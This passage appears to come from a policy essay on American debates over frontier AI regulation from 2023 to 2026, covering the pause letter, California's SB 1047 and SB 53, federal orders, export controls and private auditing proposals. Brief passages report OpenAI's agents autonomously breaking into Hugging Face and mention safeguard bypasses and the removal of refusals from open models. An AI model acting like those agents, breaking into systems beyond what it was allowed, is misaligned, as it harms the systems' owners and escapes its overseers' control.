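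Enforcement also burdens companies other than Nvidia. Data centres abroad must now investigate who owns their customers, and the legal basis for this requirement is doubtful. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power as a service was outside its rules. The bureau had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, presumably because it thought it needed one. Yet BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited supplying chips for such rentals, so companies that followed the earlier advice could face penalties. People who prefer ex post remedies to licences usually want the law to be clear in advance, and BIS's handling of rentals is a poor example of either approach.

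### Which ground fits

National security explains the chip controls better than any other ground for a catastrophe exception. The rules depend on where the buyer's company is headquartered, and a chip that needs a licence in Shanghai doesn't need one in Ohio. Trump has ordered agencies to remove ten regulations for each new one, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted its January 2026 rule because the rule's main benefit was to national security. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, gives the same purpose and does not mention accidents.

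Controllability explains which exports the government licenses. It licenses chips, which are physical goods made in a few factories, but has given up on licensing model weights, which are files. A severity ground would treat the two alike, because a model that could help to kill millions is as dangerous as the chips used to train it. An advocate who supports the controls because of severity therefore has reason to be dissatisfied with them, since they don't restrict American developers and they allow finished models to be exported. The other two grounds don't apply, because the chips are general-purpose products and the buyers pay for them.

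The national security justification can be extended as easily for chips as it was for encryption. In his testimony, Ball asked whether the United States and its allies should also keep China out of the market for ordinary chips, such as those in cars and appliances, since a country that dominated their supply could bring other economies to a halt. His own complaint about rules that lead to more rules would apply to that restriction too.

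## Positions on frontier AI from 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, American advocates gave several reasons for opposing rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In disputes over a proposed pause, two California bills and federal policy under President Trump, they doubted the danger, the remedy, or the right of that particular government to act. An advocate who doubts only the remedy could support a better one later, but one who doubts the danger would need new evidence first.

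### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Like the precautionary principle, this condition puts the burden of proof on developers.

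Adam Thierer answered within two weeks in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, written with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution. They wrote that people should take AI's potential challenges seriously but opposed a pause. They argued that it might delay medical advances, such as earlier detection of strokes and cancers, and that civil rights law, consumer protection law and agencies' powers to recall defective products already applied to AI. They also argued that China would catch up if democracies stopped, and noted that the Soviet Union had secretly ignored the treaty against biological weapons.

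The three writers attacked a "unilateral halt", but the signatories had asked for a pause that included all the key actors and that outsiders could verify. The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is a fair reason to doubt that such a pause would hold. It is a weaker reason to have no rule, since the United States stayed in the treaty and kept its own ban on biological weapons after learning of the breach.

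Tyler Cowen also concentrated on the remedy, arguing in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023) that a slowdown would achieve very little, politicise AI, weaken national security and perhaps drive talent away from American companies. He asked what proof would allow work to resume, and feared that politicians would extend the pause indefinitely. Marginal Revolution's *The permanent pause?* (2023) similarly complained that the signatories had ignored how badly governments regulate simpler things. These would be good objections to a badly designed pause even if the signatories were right about the danger.

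Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce took a milder position, opposing the pause but calling for policymakers to take a proactive part in building AI governance (Richards 2023). The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Pausing AI development would be a mistake. Congress shouldn’t meddle* argued the reverse of the letter's proposal, that industry should continue development and the government should "pump the brakes".

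Other critics doubted the danger itself. In Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Ronald Bailey listed failed predictions, including a Smithsonian official's forecast that 75% of animal species would die out before 2000, and concluded that people should take AI fears "with a grain of salt". *No to the AI Pause*, in the economic growth newsletter Faster, Please!, included the argument that AI is "neither alive nor magic" and that Elon Musk's old warnings about it had been wrong. Bailey's list is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of doom, but it is weak evidence about human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a forecast that came true.

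### Licences, cartels and a global regulator

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that Congress should create a national or international body to license AI developers. Three weeks later, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023) dismissed the fear of killer AI as a category error. He also called the fear unscientific, asking what hypothesis anyone could test and how people would know they were approaching a danger zone.

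He then turned to motives, using the economists' story of "Baptists and Bootleggers", in which Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wicked and bootleggers profited from the ban. In AI, he argued, people who sincerely fear catastrophe provide cover for chief executives who want licensing rules that would keep out start-ups and open-source developers. His example was the banking reform of 2010, which was meant to restrain the biggest banks but left them bigger. He wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI "whatsoever".

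Andreessen's best objection, the one about cartels, applies to any licensing scheme, however real the danger. It doesn't show whether the danger is real, because a self-interested person can give an accurate warning. Andreessen has interests too. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs noted in an annotated copy that Andreessen earns more the more AI succeeds. Jacobs also pointed out that Andreessen called AI tutors "infinitely compassionate" before insisting that AI is only code and wants nothing. Andreessen's request for a test was still reasonable, and anyone who makes it seriously has a reason to support measuring what models can do.

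Thierer opposed both licensing and a worldwide regulator. In the Technology Liberation Front summary of his June 2023 study, he called global controls "both unwise and unlikely to work", though he accepted that treaties can help against some malicious uses of AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute instead objected that people proposing licences, a federal agency or an international body had usually failed to specify the problem or to show that their remedy would work. A proposal that did both would have answered most of this objection.

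Two people whom the light-touch camp might have expected as allies were much less hostile to intervention. Vitalik Buterin had donated cryptocurrency worth \$665.8 million to the Future of Life Institute before it published the letter. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist who later supported export controls on chips, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety", a government-controlled laboratory with exclusive authority over high-risk research.

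### The technopanic paper

A year later, Thierer returned to these arguments in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a paper for the Abundance Institute written with Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and Taylor Barkley, the institute's director of public policy. They began by granting that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats", but argued that extreme rhetoric was crowding out sober discussion and pushing politicians towards harsh laws. They listed Hammond's proposal among the schemes for nationalising AI.

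The paper's account of incentives is persuasive in places. Disaster stories attract more newspaper readers, and companies may benefit if customers believe their product is fearsomely powerful. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors cite interviews with early signatories of the pause letter, most of whom did not expect an apocalypse. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

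Their evidence that the letters changed public opinion is weaker. In a pair of Monmouth University polls that they call perhaps the most insightful, the share of Americans very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. But Monmouth published the second poll on 15 February 2023, five weeks before the pause letter and a day before the newspaper story about a Microsoft chatbot that the paper treats as a turning point, so neither the letter nor the story can explain the rise. In another poll, which does cover the right months, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, but that question wasn't about extinction.

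The link to legislation is uncertain for a similar reason. State legislators had introduced nearly 600 AI bills by April 2024, up from more than 90 by the previous summer. That count doesn't show why they wrote the bills, and the paper acknowledges that some lawmakers were reacting to more mundane risks. Italy, for instance, blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy.

Their comparison with nuclear weapons is the weakest part of their argument. They reason that if the world has managed the risks of weapons of mass destruction so far, it is much more likely to manage "a nonweapon technology like AI". They describe the management of nuclear risk as voluntary and "multistakeholder", but governments control nuclear materials through licences, inspections and criminal law, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds the countries that join it. If this record is reassuring, it is partly evidence for ex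 ante control.

Thierer's view of when to regulate didn't change between 2023 and 2024. In April 2023 he and his co-authors wanted new rules to respond to "actual, rather than anticipated, problems". In 2024 the technopanic paper advised policymakers to act on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". Taken literally, this advice would rule out even the narrow exception in his earlier books, since an unprecedented catastrophe is hypothetical until it happens. He may have meant only to exclude dangers for which there is no evidence. That position would be easier to defend, but he would have to say what counts as evidence.

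### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed the first American bill aimed mainly at catastrophes from frontier AI. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than \$100 million of computing to train. It defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties, or at least \$500 million of damage, that such a model caused or materially enabled. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the harm had to come about in one of these ways, or be comparably grave:

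- somebody created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carried out or gave instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- the model, acting without supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The last item covers misalignment as well as misuse, because it applies even when no human is guilty. What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have been a crime if people had done it, although the damage was far below \$500 million.

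California's *SB 1047* required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, as Fortune (2024) reported, and to be able to switch off the models they controlled. The California Legislature's text of the bill gave the state's attorney general access to each developer's full safety protocol and prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident that raised this risk, even if nobody had been hurt. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, companies renting out very large amounts of computing power would also have to check who their customers were.

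The final bill was still ex ante control because its duties applied before any harm, but it did not require the "permission" Thierer objects to, since no official had to approve a model before its release. An earlier version would have given oversight to a new Frontier Model Division, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but legislators later removed the division.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, for reasons that differed from those of most light-touch advocates. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that a threshold based on cost and computing would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve and with those who thought California had no role. The Los Angeles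 Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in high-risk settings.

Events soon supported his point about size. At the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers, about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model that December come to at most

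$$2{,}800{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \approx 10^{25}$$

operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. But the obvious way to answer Newsom's objection is to regulate more models, which Andreessen and Thierer would like even less.

Other opponents argued that the state lacked authority. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. OpenAI had told Wiener that the federal government should set the rules, rather than leaving them to a patchwork of state laws. That objection doesn't deny the danger, and OpenAI could hardly have denied it, since it tested its models for help with biological weapons under its own safety policy.

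Thierer objected to state authority over AI, but he probably would not accept the same rules from Congress either. He joined coalition letters against California's SB 1047 in June and August 2024 and welcomed the veto with an article called "California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism". A list he kept shows that he had also written against federal licensing and against President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which he said threatened to put AI "in a regulatory cage". The prospect of fifty different sets of rules gave him another reason to oppose a kind of regulation that he rejected at any level.

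Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 just as bluntly in a February 2024 post headlined "California's Effort to Strangle AI". He objected to the bill's method, preferring rules about what people do with AI to rules about models, so his later support for a different kind of rule doesn't contradict his early opposition.

### SB 53

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It still focused on catastrophe but dropped most of what opponents had disliked about the earlier bill.

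| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and open it to the attorney general | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Switching off | Developers must be able to do it | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
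| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training the model, for a first violation that caused harm | \$1 million per violation |

The legislature weakened SB 53 further before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the July version still required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to keep that ability. By September, according to the California State Assembly, amendments had cut the maximum penalty from \$10 million to \$1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. For a company with \$500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for the stricter duties, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's sales. The change to incident reports moved the bill towards ex post remedies, since officials may no longer hear of some near misses, from which aviation investigators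 have learned a great deal.

Ball reacted much more warmly to SB 53. In August 2025 he praised its drafters for "a measure of legislative restraint". In October 2024, between the two bills, he had written an article for *Time* with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to become dangerous very soon. They asked for more transparency from frontier developers and protection for whistleblowers. So before SB 53 existed, Ball had already become concerned that the public knew too little about frontier models. He later dropped his objection to Wiener's legislation because the legislation had changed. Neither shift in his position shows that he had come to think SB 1047 was right.

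Andreessen Horowitz did not soften its position in the same way. In September 2025 its lawyers argued that many state AI bills might violate the constitutional limits on states' power over interstate commerce. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European safety arrangements as complying with California's bill. This position accepted most of the bill's substance and mainly disputed whose rules should apply. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

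David Sacks, by then the White House adviser on AI, responded in October by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This is Andreessen's bootlegger argument applied to one company. The argument fits SB 53 poorly, because the law exempts start-ups with little revenue from most of its duties, whereas a licensing requirement would have burdened them as much as their larger rivals.

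### The failed moratorium on state laws

In May 2024, Thierer proposed his own remedy for the spread of state bills, a "learning period moratorium" during which governments would hold off on regulating AI. He put it to a House committee the following spring in a filing, *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025), where he described state regulation as premature. On the same day, he, Ball and the free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff published an essay arguing that state AI rules threaten innovation and free speech.

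In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The moratorium exempted criminal laws and laws of general application but had no exception for catastrophic risk, so a law like SB 53 would have been unenforceable. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to tie the moratorium to federal broadband money. On 1 July, after a compromise with a shorter term collapsed, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

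Opponents of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws were mostly concerned about issues other than extinction. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove it from the bill, was worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI could copy, and many Republican governors defended their states' right to legislate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did raise the larger dangers, and called a ten-year ban too blunt when AI was advancing so quickly.

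Cowen's questions about the 2023 pause apply equally to the House's proposed ban on state AI laws. Somebody would have to decide what evidence would end the learning period, and a temporary ban on laws can become permanent as easily as a temporary ban on training. The House's ban would have lasted ten years, whereas Thierer would require legislators to renew a new technology rule after two. Supporters could answer that fifty different state laws are hard to undo once companies have built their products around them. That is a good argument for a single national standard, but the House bill did not include one.

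### The AI Action Plan

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan. Trump had asked for the plan in a January order, issued after he repealed Biden's. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the introduction with Sacks and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. Ball, who spent four months at the White House that year, was one of the plan's main drafters.

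Most of the plan's recommendations are meant to speed up AI development. They include having agencies look for rules that hold AI back, issuing data centre permits sooner, and having federal agencies consider a state's AI rules before giving it discretionary money for AI. The plan also supports open-weight models.

But the plan says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", naming cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is to test frontier models for these dangers with their developers. The Biden administration created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The plan also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, mainly because the armed forces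 can't rely on systems whose workings nobody can explain. The most concrete of these measures is a requirement to screen DNA orders.

CAISI's tests are voluntary, and the plan sets no consequence for a model that does badly. Biden's order, by contrast, had required the largest developers to report their safety tests to the government. Still, CAISI's tests partly meet Andreessen's demand for a way to tell when people are getting into a danger zone.

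The emphasis on misuse matches what Sacks wrote in August 2025, that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong because no single model had raced ahead to superintelligence. Someone with that view can still want officials to check whether a model helps terrorists make a pathogen. The exception is based on national security, which also explains why the plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls.

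People who had wanted more regulation liked these parts of the AI Action Plan. Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, titled his review "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good". Anthropic welcomed the testing but wanted the government to require transparency. Ball later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Hammond works.

### The December order

On 11 December 2025 Trump returned to the subject of state AI laws with an executive order. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked Sacks and Kratsios to propose a federal law that would override state AI rules.

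Under the order, the proposed federal law would not override state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI, but these exemptions do not apply to the lawsuits or the funding conditions. None of them covers catastrophic risk, so the order gave SB 53 no protection. An earlier draft, leaked in November, singled out California's law and dismissed the risk behind it as speculation. The signed version instead criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

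An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed a frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, later that month. Andreessen Horowitz also published an outline of a federal law that would punish harmful uses of AI, set a national transparency standard for models, and have the federal government address catastrophic cyber and national security risks. In 2023 Andreessen had written, "We don't even need new laws." The outline is partly a way to displace state laws, and it represents the firm's position, not necessarily his. Even so, the firm was now proposing that a new law address catastrophic misuse, though it did not propose the same for misalignment.

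## Positions on frontier AI in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it let a small group of organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Advocates of permissionless innovation now had to say who should decide whether to sell such a model.

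### Dean Ball's one exception

Dean Ball began 2026 opposed to government safety or security standards for frontier models. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February Hyperdimensional post about AI systems that help build their successors, he admitted that the country was relying mainly on "faith in the frontier labs". He still didn't want standards "at this time" because he doubted that policymakers could design them.

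By April, Ball thought laissez-faire was unlikely to work. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he agreed with critics of regulation that America had succeeded with computers and the internet by leaving them alone, but added that "AI really is different". He saw Mythos as both a weapon and a very useful business product, so he wanted a policy that would let companies sell such models widely without ignoring the harm they could do to a power station.

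He rejected nationalisation because foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at the leading laboratories, and a government project might not be able to employ them. He also rejected a licensing agency like the Food and Drug Administration because he thought the risks of a general-purpose technology were too varied for one agency, which would also face pressure from the industry and its opponents. He proposed a national transparency standard for the most serious dangers, based on the state laws in California and New York, and more money for federal testing. He also wanted a network of private organisations to verify companies' safety claims.

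Mythos probably changed Dean Ball's mind less than the dates suggest. He called it "right about on trend" for a model of its size. A year earlier, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already proposed that private bodies certify developers under government oversight. That plan is compatible with his objection in February to standards that officials write, because it has the private bodies write them.

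Ball set out the whole position in May in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in Hyperdimensional. He describes himself as a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy" and opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including rules on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation, taxes to protect jobs, and pauses in development. The only kind he supports is "the management of potential catastrophic risks from AI by the state". He defines these risks as extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system. He excludes existential risk, which he describes as the idea that AI will itself want to kill or enslave humanity.

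He gives four reasons for the exception:

1. Catastrophes are very bad.
2. National defence is a central reason for having a state.
3. Companies have too little incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost more than they are worth. If someone used an Anthropic model to do \$5 trillion of damage when the company was worth \$800 billion, it could pay at most 16% of the bill.
4. Once models can serve as weapons, the state will get involved whatever libertarians say.

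The first and third reasons rest on severity, and the second on national security. The fourth isn't one of the five grounds for an exception, although Ball says it may be the most important. It would hold even if the danger were small, as long as officials believed in the danger. He fears that the security agencies will try to keep frontier AI to themselves, which he calls "the ultimate dystopia to avoid". He therefore wants libertarians to help define the state's role narrowly before officials define it broadly.

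A dispute over military contracts had sharpened this fear. Ball told the writer Yascha Mounk in March that Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department barred it from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that choose and kill human targets on their own. The Trump administration accepted those limits in July 2025 but later found them too onerous. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the department, by then renamed the Department of War, designated Claude a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies like Huawei. The case shows that officials will punish a company that resists them, but not that they want to keep AI from the public.

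Ball's definitions of catastrophic and existential risk both exclude the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because nobody had misused the agents and they were not trying to kill anyone. If agents like these had shut down a country's hospitals, his first and third reasons would have applied as strongly as they do to a terrorist. His proposals already went a little further than his definition, because the audits he described in June would cover how companies use AI to improve AI.

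### The informal review of new models

In May the White House considered an official review of powerful models before their release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objected that this would in effect require government sign-off. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a "brief flirtation" with licensing, after which Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. The order lets developers offer the government early access to advanced models, which officials may review for up to 30 days, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Its most important clause, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, provides that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing.

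Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. According to the national security site War on the Rocks, Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both down for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

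Ball had predicted that the voluntary programme would turn into compulsory approval, and on 26 June he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that he had been right. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. He also warned that the policy would break the AI industry within three to six months, because companies recover the cost of training a model in its first few months of wide sale. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, so that warning was never tested.

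Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the government's informal process might be worse than the "FDA for AI" that libertarians dread. He thinks such an agency would be a bad idea, open to capture and political favouritism, but that it would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic said that officials had tested its model and assured the company it was safe. The government then restricted the model on verbal evidence, after another company claimed to have found a way around the model's safeguards.

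Londoño therefore asked Congress for a statute with checks on regulators and requirements that "apply only to significant risks". The request is surprising from a libertarian institute, but it reflects fear of arbitrary power more than a new view of the danger. If the government is going to interfere anyway, a company is better off with a regulator it can take to court.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, made a similar complaint in July. In the passage reprinted in Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, he says that the review can hold up a model with little public explanation, a delay that a rich company may survive but a start-up can't. He would accept targeted rules on the models that government systems use, on sensitive data and on what the big American platforms distribute.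 His concern there is national security, including the risk that Chinese servers collect Americans' data.

Pethokoukis recommends treating models as normal products if super-advanced AI isn't on the horizon, and he says five out of six technologists in one survey forecast that it isn't. The other one in six think otherwise. Most people would insure against a fire that had a one-in-six chance of happening, so the survey supports his conclusion only if the precautions are expensive or the danger is small.

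Tyler Cowen's view in 2026 comes from a remark that Ball quotes with approval. Cowen wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that are somewhat useful for safety and give governments "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control". This is consistent with his opposition to the 2023 pause, since a mild, lasting rule is very different from a halt. But he accepts permanent government involvement, partly to satisfy officials who might otherwise demand more.

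Pethokoukis credits Adam Thierer with explaining the faults of the informal review. Thierer also blamed Anthropic for the review. According to a post quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington" by inviting controls on frontier models.

Ball and Thierer both fear government control of AI, but they disagree about what would cause it. Thierer's complaint implies that a company that asks for regulation will get more than it wanted. Ball thinks that libertarians who deny the danger leave the security agencies to write the rules, and that denial at best "buys you a little time". The events of June give each some support. A voluntary scheme became something close to licensing within ten days. But the Commerce Department used export powers it already had, so defeating every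 AI bill in Congress would not have stopped the department.

### How private verification would work

Ball's remedy is to regulate the companies and not their individual models, which change too fast for any rule to keep up. His April article and his June essay, which the AI training company SmarterX summarises in SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, together describe a system with four steps:

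1. Congress makes the state laws national, so that every frontier developer has to publish a safety plan.
2. The government certifies private auditors, as it does accountants, but carries out no reviews itself.
3. The auditors inspect each company and compare what it does with what its plan promises.
4. They report whether the company's claims are true, and answer officials' questions about national security.

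The 2025 paper also proposed encouraging developers to join voluntarily by protecting them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. That protection would weaken the product liability that David Sacks relies on, so the two main light-touch alternatives to licensing partly conflict.

This is ex ante control, but no official has to approve a model, so it mostly meets Thierer's objection to asking permission. It might also have helped in the OpenAI case. If the company had promised to isolate its dangerous tests, an auditor reading its records in June might have asked about the message board that an internal team had noticed in late May.

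The weakest point is that auditors would check each company against its own plan. A company that promised little and kept its word would pass, while one that promised a lot and fell slightly short would fail, so companies would soon learn to promise less. Congress could specify which dangers every plan must cover and how, but then officials would be writing the standards, which Ball doubted they could do.

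Another problem is that AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors would be tempted to pick lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch to a more generous agency, and many securities with top ratings later failed. The government could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers, although that would give officials more influence over the auditors.

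Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, asks who would choose to audit an AI laboratory instead of working in one. He guesses that the United States has about 500 top-tier researchers, and the laboratories pay them enormous salaries. But very few companies need auditing. Ten auditors for each of six developers would be 60 people, or 12% of his 500, and not every auditor has to be a top researcher. The three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents learned a great deal in six days.

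The consequences of a bad report are also unclear. If the only penalty is embarrassment, a company far ahead of its rivals may accept it. A good report may not help much either. Anthropic said it already had assurances from the government's own testers when the Commerce Department acted. A private auditor's certificate would hardly have protected it better unless a law required officials to respect it. Finally, American auditors could not inspect a Chinese developer that publishes its models for anyone to download.

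California will try voluntary independent verification of AI systems from 1 January 2027. Under SB 813, the state will set requirements for the "independent verification organizations" that assess these systems, according to the California State Senate. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Since no company has to take part, the scheme will show whether good auditors exist before it shows whether they can restrain a reckless developer.

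Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body to oversee AI companies, modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, prefer a new expert agency that enforces testing and transparency. Hassabis's proposed body would oversee the companies whose heads praised it, which is a reason to look closely at who would control it.

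Ball has interests here too. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported on 19 June that he was joining OpenAI. Since 6 July he has led a team there whose subjects include catastrophic risk and AI that improves AI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. Ball's *Biography* also lists advisory work for METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, two of the groups his April article named as early examples of private verifiers. He had published the proposal more than a year before the job, so the job can't explain its origin. But the plan suits OpenAI much better than licensing would, and he had accepted the job by the time of the June essay, although he said that the views were his own.

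The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in an October lecture at Harvard, Ball criticised the AI industry for assuming that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society. A hostile review, The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, claims that his remedies included limiting information about AI to a trusted few and "perhaps" nationalising the industry. That would reverse what he wrote in April and May, and one critic's paraphrase is weak evidence for so large a change. Still, he was clearly worried about a danger that involves no criminal, which his May exception doesn't cover.

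### R Street on open models and the ban bill

Writers at the R Street Institute mostly argued against particular controls. Mark Dalton's *Model Panic* (2026) defends open-weight models, though it grants that they carry risks, as open-source operating systems do. Dalton asks whether restricting one company's model controls the capability or only decides who can get it easily. His evidence is that similar hacking abilities appeared outside Project Glasswing within weeks. The day after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, which he says comes within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price.

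The controllability ground is a good argument against expecting much from restrictions on one model, but a less convincing reason for comfort. Leicht points out in *Locked Down*, an August essay, that the administration accepted Fable 5 only after Anthropic had demonstrated software that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and that users can train such safeguards out of an open model. He expects officials to insist on being "asked for permission rather than forgiveness" once they see the danger. If he is right, the spread of open models will make governments more anxious to control AI, as Ball fears.

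Thierer talked about the same subject that month with Milton Mueller on an American Enterprise Institute podcast. According to R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026), they discussed whether existing law and liability could deal with AI's harms without letting governments decide which models can be released. Thierer offered much the same alternatives in 2023.

His main target in September was a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which he wrote with Nicholas Thielman, describes the bill as imposing an indefinite pause on AI development, creating a new cabinet department to monitor and control AI, and setting prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill would also have the administration seek international agreements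 on safety standards.

Thierer and Thielman call the bill an "unprecedented expansion of government power" over technology and speech. They cite a projection that companies will invest \$10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, about \$1.3 trillion a year. That figure makes the bill look very costly, and Cass Sunstein's question about what a precaution sacrifices counts heavily against a ban. But the figure doesn't measure how likely a disaster is, and a narrower rule would put much less of the investment at risk.

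They also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself, because he has proposed a public fund financed by the profits of the AI companies he now wants to restrain. They suspect that his real aim is government control. But governments both tax cigarettes and try to reduce smoking. Sanders could consistently want the public to share the profits of ordinary AI while forbidding one kind of system. The bill could be right or wrong regardless of his motives.

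Thierer can oppose this bill and still accept some exceptions to permissionless innovation. The clearest ones he has set out are still hard law for genuine existential threats, from 2020, and some precaution against autonomous weapons, from 2023. Neither comes close to supporting a general pause. The first could support a much narrower rule on frontier AI if he judged that the risk had the necessary "scope, severity, and probability". Thierer and Ball both reject licensing and bans, and they differ mainly in that Thierer has not made that judgement about models like Mythos.

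### The dispute over pacing and the White House accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

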